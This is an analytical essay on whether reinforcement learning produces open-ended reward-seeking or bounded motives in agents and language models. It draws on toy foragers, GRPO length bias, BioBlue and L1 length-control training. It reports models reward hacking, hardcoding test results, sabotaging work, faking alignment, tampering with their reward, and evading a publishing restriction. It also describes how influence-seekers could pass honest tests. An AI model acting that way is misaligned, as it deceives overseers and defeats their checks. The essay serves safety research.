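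Adding environments changes the balance through transfer, the extent to which an improvement in one environment carries over to the others. Suppose reward-seeking and its skill transfer perfectly, while local rules don't transfer at all. With 100 environments like the one above, the rate for p rises a hundredfold to about 0.3, while the rate for l stays at 0.21. Reward-seeking now takes over before the local rules catch up. Only the relative speeds affect where training ends, so the result is the same if the total amount of training is fixed. In that case, each local rule gets a hundredth of the practice, while reward-seeking gets all of it. Trait Selection Decomposition also predicts a shift in this direction.

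The post defines critical diversity as the number of environments at which reward-seeking starts to win. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The same pattern appeared in simulations of up to 10,000 varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

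Training on varied tasks favours whatever rule the tasks share, so variety alone does not favour an open-ended motive. If a forager trains on many tasks where more is always better and on one with a target, nearly every task reinforces "get more", and stopping is a local exception. If every task has a target, and the targets differ, the general rule is to find out how much is enough and then stop, while "eat below level 10" is specific to one target.

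*Physics of RL* describes some of its toy model's assumptions as unrealistic, including that practice in one way of thinking never improves the other, that transfers simply add up, and that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking. It proposes testing these assumptions in language models built for the purpose, where researchers could measure or set each quantity.

A commenter pointed out that the model doesn't account for the capacity that skills take up. If networks have limited capacity, one general skill takes up less of it than thousands of local ones, which would favour reward-seeking even more. But if an agent can use reasoning about reward only once it has the local skill, that reasoning takes up extra capacity without improving its behaviour, so training should not produce it. The forager's case looks more like the second, because once it has learned that food fills it up,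 working out that eating earns points doesn't help it decide what to do.

A disposition that generalises across tasks is also not necessarily reward-seeking. The same commenter noted that arithmetic transfers well across tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, and the post's author agreed that the same is probably true of useful abstract reasoning. Another commenter thought that motives tied to a context might be easier to improve, because they bring the most effective strategies to mind. If so, motives tied to a context would be easier to learn than general ones. A model that reasons about reward also need not behave badly, since it might work out what a good grader would reward and then do that.

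### Simplicity

People often argue that training favours open-ended goals because they are simpler. "Get food until level 10" needs a threshold and a way to compare the gauge with it, and "get food" needs neither. In the two-weight network that learned to eat at levels 4 and 10, always eating requires only a large general tendency to eat, but stopping at the target also requires a second weight.

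Suppose each extra bit of description halves a rule's prior probability. Picking one threshold out of 16 possible levels takes four bits, so "get more" starts with a modest advantage of 16 to 1. With the method of Orseau and colleagues, a single instance of resting in surplus shifted the odds by 19 to 1 the other way. Gradient training uses evidence less efficiently, as the slow correction in the illustration shows, but the comparison suggests that simplicity determines which rule is learned mainly where surplus is absent.

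The threshold may also be easier to learn than it seems. If the forager's input includes its signed distance from the target, a network can use the sign of that one number, and the same rule works for every target. Language models' training text already contains much about being full, finishing a job and having enough, so they don't have to learn these ideas from the reward.

Simplicity can also favour bounded motives, because a reflex that depends on the gauge level needs no general optimizer. "Eat if the gauge reads below 10" is a short rule from an input to an action. An open-ended maximizer of food has to recognize food in new forms and find ways of getting it. If it hoards competently in places it has never seen, it probably needs some model of the consequences of its actions. The argument that a maximizer is simpler because it needs no threshold applies only to the goal, not to what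 is needed to pursue it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* draws the same distinction, between the simplicity of a goal by itself and that of all the weights involved in pursuing it.

A network that already plans for other reasons has most of the machinery it needs to pursue a goal, so the difference between a bounded goal and an open-ended one may matter again. Pressure for speed favours reflexes, since a fixed response is quicker than working out a plan. So for a small forager, simplicity probably favours habits over motives of any kind, and the likely failure is a habit of eating regardless of how full it is. General motives are more plausible in a large model trained on many tasks, but it isn't clear that they would be open-ended.

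When an agent has no reflex suited to a new task but knows what would score well, training strengthens whichever general motive led it to the right action. Kludges are therefore most stable when training has little variety, for instance when a developer uses only a handful of reward functions.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that fitness-seekers have two advantages over other kinds of model. They have one goal that applies in every context, as schemers do, so training reinforces it in more situations than it reinforces the motives of a kludge. They also don't need to reason, as schemers do, that scoring well will serve some further purpose. A schemer also has to keep the rule that it should stop scoring well if a better plan comes along. It never uses that rule in training, so it may lose the rule and become a fitness-seeker.

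However, many long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme, while far fewer goals amount to fitness-seeking, so an agent with a roughly random goal would more likely be a schemer. How much weight this argument deserves depends on whether training selects goals roughly at random.

Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The evidence from existing models is mixed. The o3 checkpoints became more responsive to their grader during training, while vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code. It adds that this misbehaviour is not yet coherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

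A set-point reward limits only some kinds of fitness-seeker. One kind wants reward in the current episode. Another wants the return that follows its current action, which is what policy-gradient training reinforces. The cap on drive-reduction rewards limits what either can gain, as long as nobody tampers with the reward. A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to keep its influence over how the deployed system behaves, even if it has to give up reward. It would stop eating at level 10 in training because agents that stop get selected. Influence has no set point, so the reward doesn't limit how much of it the agent would seek.

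A developer might try to expose these motives with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, which truthfully offers an agent a high reward for doing something undesirable. For the forager, the offer could be 100 points for eating at level 14. An agent that wanted reward in the current episode would eat. An agent with a bounded motive would rest, but so would an influence-seeker, because it would expect the developer to retrain or discard it if it ate. Rejecting the agents that eat could therefore leave the developer with influence-seekers that look bounded.

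Developers can also try to change which motive training strengthens when it rewards an action. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions permit or request the behaviour that the reward encourages, such as cheating. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training should strengthen its tendency to follow instructions rather than a desire for reward. A designer of set-point rewards could similarly tell a language model in deficit episodes that it is hungry and should eat until it is full. Rewarding it for eating should then strengthen a bounded motive, even though the model never reaches surplus.

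Developers cannot easily check whether training reinforces the disposition they intend. Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that inoculation prompting may instead reinforce reward-seeking and merely tie it to certain features of the training environments. By the same reasoning, a model told to eat until full might learn to get more food whenever a prompt mentions hunger.

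## Language models rewarded for doing more

Developers seldom train language models on set-point rewards. They usually reward a model for a correct answer, a finished task or a high mark from a grader, and none of these rewards includes a target for the amount of text or effort. Models can still learn to write more and use more effort, either because the grader favours length or because of a detail in the training algorithm.

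### Longer answers

A reward model, which grades a language model's answers, can come to reward length by accident. Developers often train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people like thorough answers, and thorough answers are usually longer, the reward model can predict many of the choices from length alone. It may then give a longer answer more points even when the extra words add nothing. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating, the squared drive eventually outweighed the bonus for tasty food, but nothing similar offsets a bonus for each extra word. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) observe in *L1* that developers often want to make models trained on human feedback less wordy.

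Models trained with programs that check only whether a mathematical answer is correct have also written longer and longer answers, even though these programs give no points for length. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. Many researchers took its lengthening answers as a sign that it was learning to check its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth could come from GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used.

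GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage (a token is a word or part of a word) and then divides it by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a model answers a question four times, and earns 1 point for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.010 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
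| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.010 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Suppose the model is heading for a wrong answer and, after 100 tokens, can either stop or write another 900. The reward is zero either way, but the update pushes ten times harder against stopping than against continuing, so the model gradually learns to continue. The ratio is the same in a choice between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, although both pushes are ten times weaker. This preference for length has no set point and ends only at the maximum length the developer allows.

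The effect reverses among right answers, because the update encourages each token more in a short answer than in a long one. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the two effects would cancel if the model could not tell whether it was succeeding. A model that can partly tell learns to finish quickly when it is doing well and to keep writing when it is stuck. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore favours shorter outputs if a model trains only on its right answers, and longer ones if it trains only on its wrong answers.

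Liu and colleagues devised Dr. GRPO partly to remove GRPO's division by length. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with each method. Answers got longer under both while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and the model's wrong answers on test questions were substantially shorter. The update itself therefore produced some of the extra length, though some accompanied real improvement.

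Liu and colleagues also found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

The reward in these experiments was accurate and bounded at 1 point per question. The bias towards length came from how the algorithm used that reward. But the longer answers are weak evidence about motives, since a habit of continuing to write when stuck would produce them just as well as a desire to write more.

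### Rewards for finishing

Agent tasks can reward effort more directly. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for completing a task and nothing otherwise, with no penalty for effort. After several failures, another attempt has a 2% chance of success. Trying again yields 0.02 points on average, while stopping or asking the user for help yields none, so training favours trying again, as it would at any chance of success above zero.

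A penalty of 0.05 points per attempt would make stopping the better choice. Alternatively, the developer could give the agent, say, 0.3 points for stopping and reporting the obstacle. The agent would then do best to stop once its chance of eventually finishing fell below 30%.

Laboratories publish little about how their agent tasks score stopping and asking, so it is unclear how often training has this flaw. Anthropic has acknowledged a broader problem, that some training environments reward misaligned behaviour. After security incidents that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect, the company renewed its efforts to fix or remove those environments. It also added to its pre-release tests a security exercise that cannot be solved by permitted means. The model should stop without reaching the goal, which a reward for completion alone would not teach it to do.

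An agent trained on a completion reward gets nothing extra for doing more once the task is complete. It does gain from trying again if it has failed, and from checking again if it is unsure whether it has succeeded. Such training should therefore produce persistence and perhaps excessive checking, but it gives the agent no particular reason to look for more to do.

### Persistence in 2026 models

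OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company had trained to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a restriction in their environment, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. In one case, the general instructions for the task required it to publish its results, but the company had told it to share them only internally. The model spent an hour looking for a way around the restriction so that it could publish them.

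OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It then retrained the model and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

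Persistence is how hard an agent works while it is short of its goal, whereas open-ended wanting shows in what the agent does after reaching it. A starving forager that breaks through a fence to get food may still stop eating at level 10. Publishing a set of results is a goal that can be completed, and OpenAI does not report that the model looked for more to publish. To detect open-ended wanting, a tester would have to watch what an agent does with spare time and resources after it finishes.

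Persistence can do harm even when the goal is bounded. A set-point reward may encourage persistence, because with a squared drive the forager gets the most reward from a meal when it is furthest below its target. The extreme case is an objective that the agent can never satisfy, which Pihlakas listed as an open problem.

Some of the unwanted behaviour may have come from forgetting. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. An agent that has forgotten its limits can overstep them without wanting more than it did at the start.

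Persistence is also often useful. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks. Many runs kept improving over long periods, and partial scores often rose steadily even in runs that never fully succeeded. A large share of the total cost went on the final hour of runs that never solved the task, so an agent that gave up sooner would have used less computing time, but it would probably have solved fewer tasks.

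Other agents stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on collecting a fixed number of distinct, valid items, which is close to a set-point task. Agents could fail by submitting duplicates or by declaring the job finished too early. In some settings, the standard agents completed none of the tasks, while agents with an added program that tracked the remaining work completed 25–50%. This suggests that the standard agents failed partly because they lost count, since an agent that can't track its progress can't reliably stop at a target.

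### Language models with a target to maintain

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target over many steps. It used two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each task 10 times for 100 steps. The models received instructions but no training on the tasks, so the experiment shows how their earlier training led them to behave when given a set point, not what training on a set-point reward would teach them.

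In the simplest homeostasis task, the model receives its current level at each step and outputs the number of potatoes it will eat. Random changes push the level up or down. After each action, the model receives a written reward, which includes a penalty if the level is too far from its target in either direction and a bonus for each unit eaten. A harder version has two independent levels, each with a target of 100, and the model outputs two numbers.

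Both models mostly succeeded with one level. They kept it close to its target and waited when a random change had pushed it too high. With two levels, both models at times drove one of them far above its target, often after a long period of regulating both well. These are the published examples from GPT-4o mini:

| Run | Start of the overeating | Amount eaten | Excess after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
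| Trial 2 | Step 67 | 5 at almost every step | 131 |
| Trial 4 | Step 42 | Between 3 and 10 at most steps | 227 |
| Trial 6 | Step 8, accelerating from step 31 | Up to 325 in one step | 10,978 |

In the last of these runs, GPT-4o mini overate one resource but kept the level of the other within 10 units of its target in all the published steps. It would pause its overeating to correct the other level, then resume. The model was therefore still coherent and able to regulate.

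Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates, but their examples of overeating come from three different GPT-4o mini runs, so it occurred in at least 3 of 10. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, describes such episodes as occasional. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, call failures on the two-level task frequent but say that some runs went well to the end. Models that started overeating usually did not recover.

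No one appears to have published a rerun on newer models. Current models can work on a task for hours, so they may well manage two levels for 100 steps. The same failure might still appear in them later, in longer or more complicated tasks.

### Maximizing or copying

One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the models fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually rewards it. Another is that developers add up the rewards for different goals during training, which can make it a good strategy to pursue one goal and neglect the rest. A third is that each model copied its own earlier answers, since it could see all of them and language models readily continue a pattern.

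The published runs contain many such patterns. When GPT-4o mini accelerated, it ate 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. In another task, the models could split 10 harvested units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, so it was best to balance them. GPT-4o mini began with 5 and 5, moved to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until it reached 0 and 10, which it was still choosing at the last step. Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted to 10 and 0 in much the same way.

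Copying can also lead a model to take too little. In a task with food that grew back, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. It was still doing this when the food supply was at its maximum and it could have taken more. An open-ended motive for food would not explain this.

Copying a pattern could make a model's errors look like greed even if the model has no preference for more. If the amounts in the pattern go down, they soon reach zero and cannot go lower, so the model seems to be neglecting a goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose saw this kind of neglect too. If the amounts go up, they have no upper limit, so the model looks like a maximizer.

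But simple copying does not fit every run. In trial 4, the amounts rose and fell irregularly as the excess grew. In trial 2, GPT-4o mini had a level 48 above its target and ate little or nothing for several steps, which brought the excess down to 31. It then began eating 5 units at a time, whereas a model copying its latest answers would have kept eating little. Copying also does not explain why runaway eating did not occur with only one level to regulate, unless a second level makes the model lose track of its instructions and rely more on its earlier answers.

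The reward for each unit eaten complicates this further, since a model might have been responding to it. But Pihlakas points out that the rewards turned negative during the runaway episodes and the models continued anyway. If they were trying to maximize something, it was not the reward they were shown.

Pihlakas has proposed testing the copying explanation by hiding the model's earlier actions. The model would see only its current levels, which are all it needs to choose well. If the overeating stopped, copying would be the likely cause. If the model saw a level of 1,000 with no history and still ate more, a tendency to maximize would become more plausible. Pihlakas presented this as a plan, without results.

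### Training to a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a language model on something much closer to a set-point reward. They added an instruction to each mathematics question, such as to think for 1,000 tokens, and used this reward:

r = C − α · |n* − n|

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n* is the requested length, n is the actual length, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. The correct answer would earn less than the wrong one only if it missed by more than about 3,300 tokens.

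The penalty is a drive with the requested length as its set point. It applies to answers that are either shorter or longer than requested, so a model that solves a problem in 400 tokens when the prompt requests 1,000 loses 0.18 points. Like the forager's reward with a bonus for tasty food, the penalty can produce behavior that is bounded around a wasteful level.

Training met the conditions under which the forager can learn to stop. The requested length varied at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, so the model could both undershoot and overshoot most targets. The prompt contained the target, and although the model had no token counter, it could estimate its progress from the text it had already written. When all the answers in a group were correct, their rewards differed only because of length, so GRPO's normalization gave even small misses a strong influence.

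The trained model, L1-Exact, had 1.5 billion parameters. Aggarwal and Welleck tested it with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, on mathematics and on subjects that had not been part of this training. They then trained it for 500 more steps, on top of the original 700, and tested it again:

| Questions | Mean error | Mean error after more training | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after more training |
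|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 3.2% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 10.9% | 31.4% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 23.6% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

The mean error compares the average length with the target, so answers that are too long offset answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error avoids this cancellation and better reflects how far individual answers missed. On mathematics, L1-Exact's answers were close to the target length on average, but individual answers often missed it.

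On general knowledge, the two errors were almost equal, which suggests that most answers missed in the same direction. The largest errors came with high targets, and Aggarwal and Welleck explain that general knowledge questions mostly don't need long reasoning. So where the training carried over imperfectly, the model probably stopped before the target rather than going past it. More training reduced the errors on unfamiliar subjects, though it slightly lowered the model's accuracy at high token counts.

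L1-Exact follows the set point when it is moved within the trained range, a test that most agents in the small experiments never faced. Aggarwal and Welleck did not measure its precision outside that range. Requesting 20,000 tokens would show whether the model had learned to follow any stated target or only familiar ones. This might well be a hard test, because training cut off answers at about 4,000 tokens, so the model had little experience of overshooting the highest targets.

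Aggarwal and Welleck also made a version called L1-Max, for users who want to limit length without specifying it exactly. They trained L1-Exact for another 120 steps with a different reward:

r = C · clip(α · (n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the length limit, more if it is shorter (up to 1), and less if it is longer. If α is again 0.0003, the reward stops rising once an answer is about 1,700 tokens below the limit. L1-Max roughly matched the accuracy of a comparable model without length control, and it often used as few as half the tokens that L1-Exact did. A length limit with a capped bonus for shorter answers therefore avoided some of the waste that an exact target encouraged.

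*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver used both rewards for a model with longer answers. Naver trained the model on requests for five fixed lengths, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, using the exact reward for about 300 steps and the maximum reward for about 100. Requesting a length between these five would be a useful test of whether the model had learned a general rule.

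### From narrow training to general dispositions

Training on mathematics changed how much L1-Exact wrote about other subjects. Aggarwal and Welleck measured only length and accuracy, so their results do not show whether the model also became more restrained in other ways, such as using fewer resources as an agent. Researchers have studied whether other trained dispositions spread in this way.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding good behaviour in some conversations can improve a model's behaviour in many other situations. At OpenAI, they added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and sensitivity to risk to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement-learning run. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training without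 these conversations on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating, harmful advice and other behaviour. The model also improved on tests unrelated to health when all the trait conversations were about health, and on health tests when none were about health or science.

The traits also persisted when the model was pushed to behave differently. Prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona had less effect, while helpful prompts worked as well as before. It also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than the comparison model, but in that experiment the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not explain the whole difference.

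Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. In their main experiments, they first gave it documents that described the cheats. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. The spread stopped when the researchers prevented the cheating, made the safety training more varied or used inoculation prompting.

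Reinforcement learning alone has sometimes had narrower effects. In 2026, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks that allowed cheating, without giving them any documents about cheating. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on some new tasks, mostly ones that resembled their training. But their results on tests of sabotage, deception and similar behaviour barely changed. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one trick and then stopped, although searching further would have earned them more reward. A slight penalty for length during training may have caused this. If so, penalizing effort in training made the models less persistent elsewhere.

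The researchers' best explanation is that the models had learned a collection of tricks and only a weak general drive for reward. They may also have trained the models too little or on too narrow a mixture of tasks. Fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of a broader change. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments in four small environments with different loopholes. There too, the exploits that models learned transferred to other tasks only in some cases. Several exploits were harder to remove when the model had learned them by reinforcement learning than by imitating another model.

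Scale may change the result. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a much larger model on 80 production environments that the company knew could be cheated. In simulated tests, this model took severe and unauthorized actions to get a high score, including tampering with its own reward. When there was no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would score well, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself. Its motive therefore applied to many kinds of task but was limited to the current episode.

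No one in these experiments rewarded a model for stopping when it had enough. A developer could test whether a model trained to stop in some domains also stops in others by adapting the method of Jagadeesh and colleagues. The developer would use training conversations that reward stopping at a sufficient amount in a few domains, such as spending money or gathering data, then test the model with other resources and on much longer tasks. Some tests would need to have no visible grader, because Anthropic's large model behaved very differently without one.
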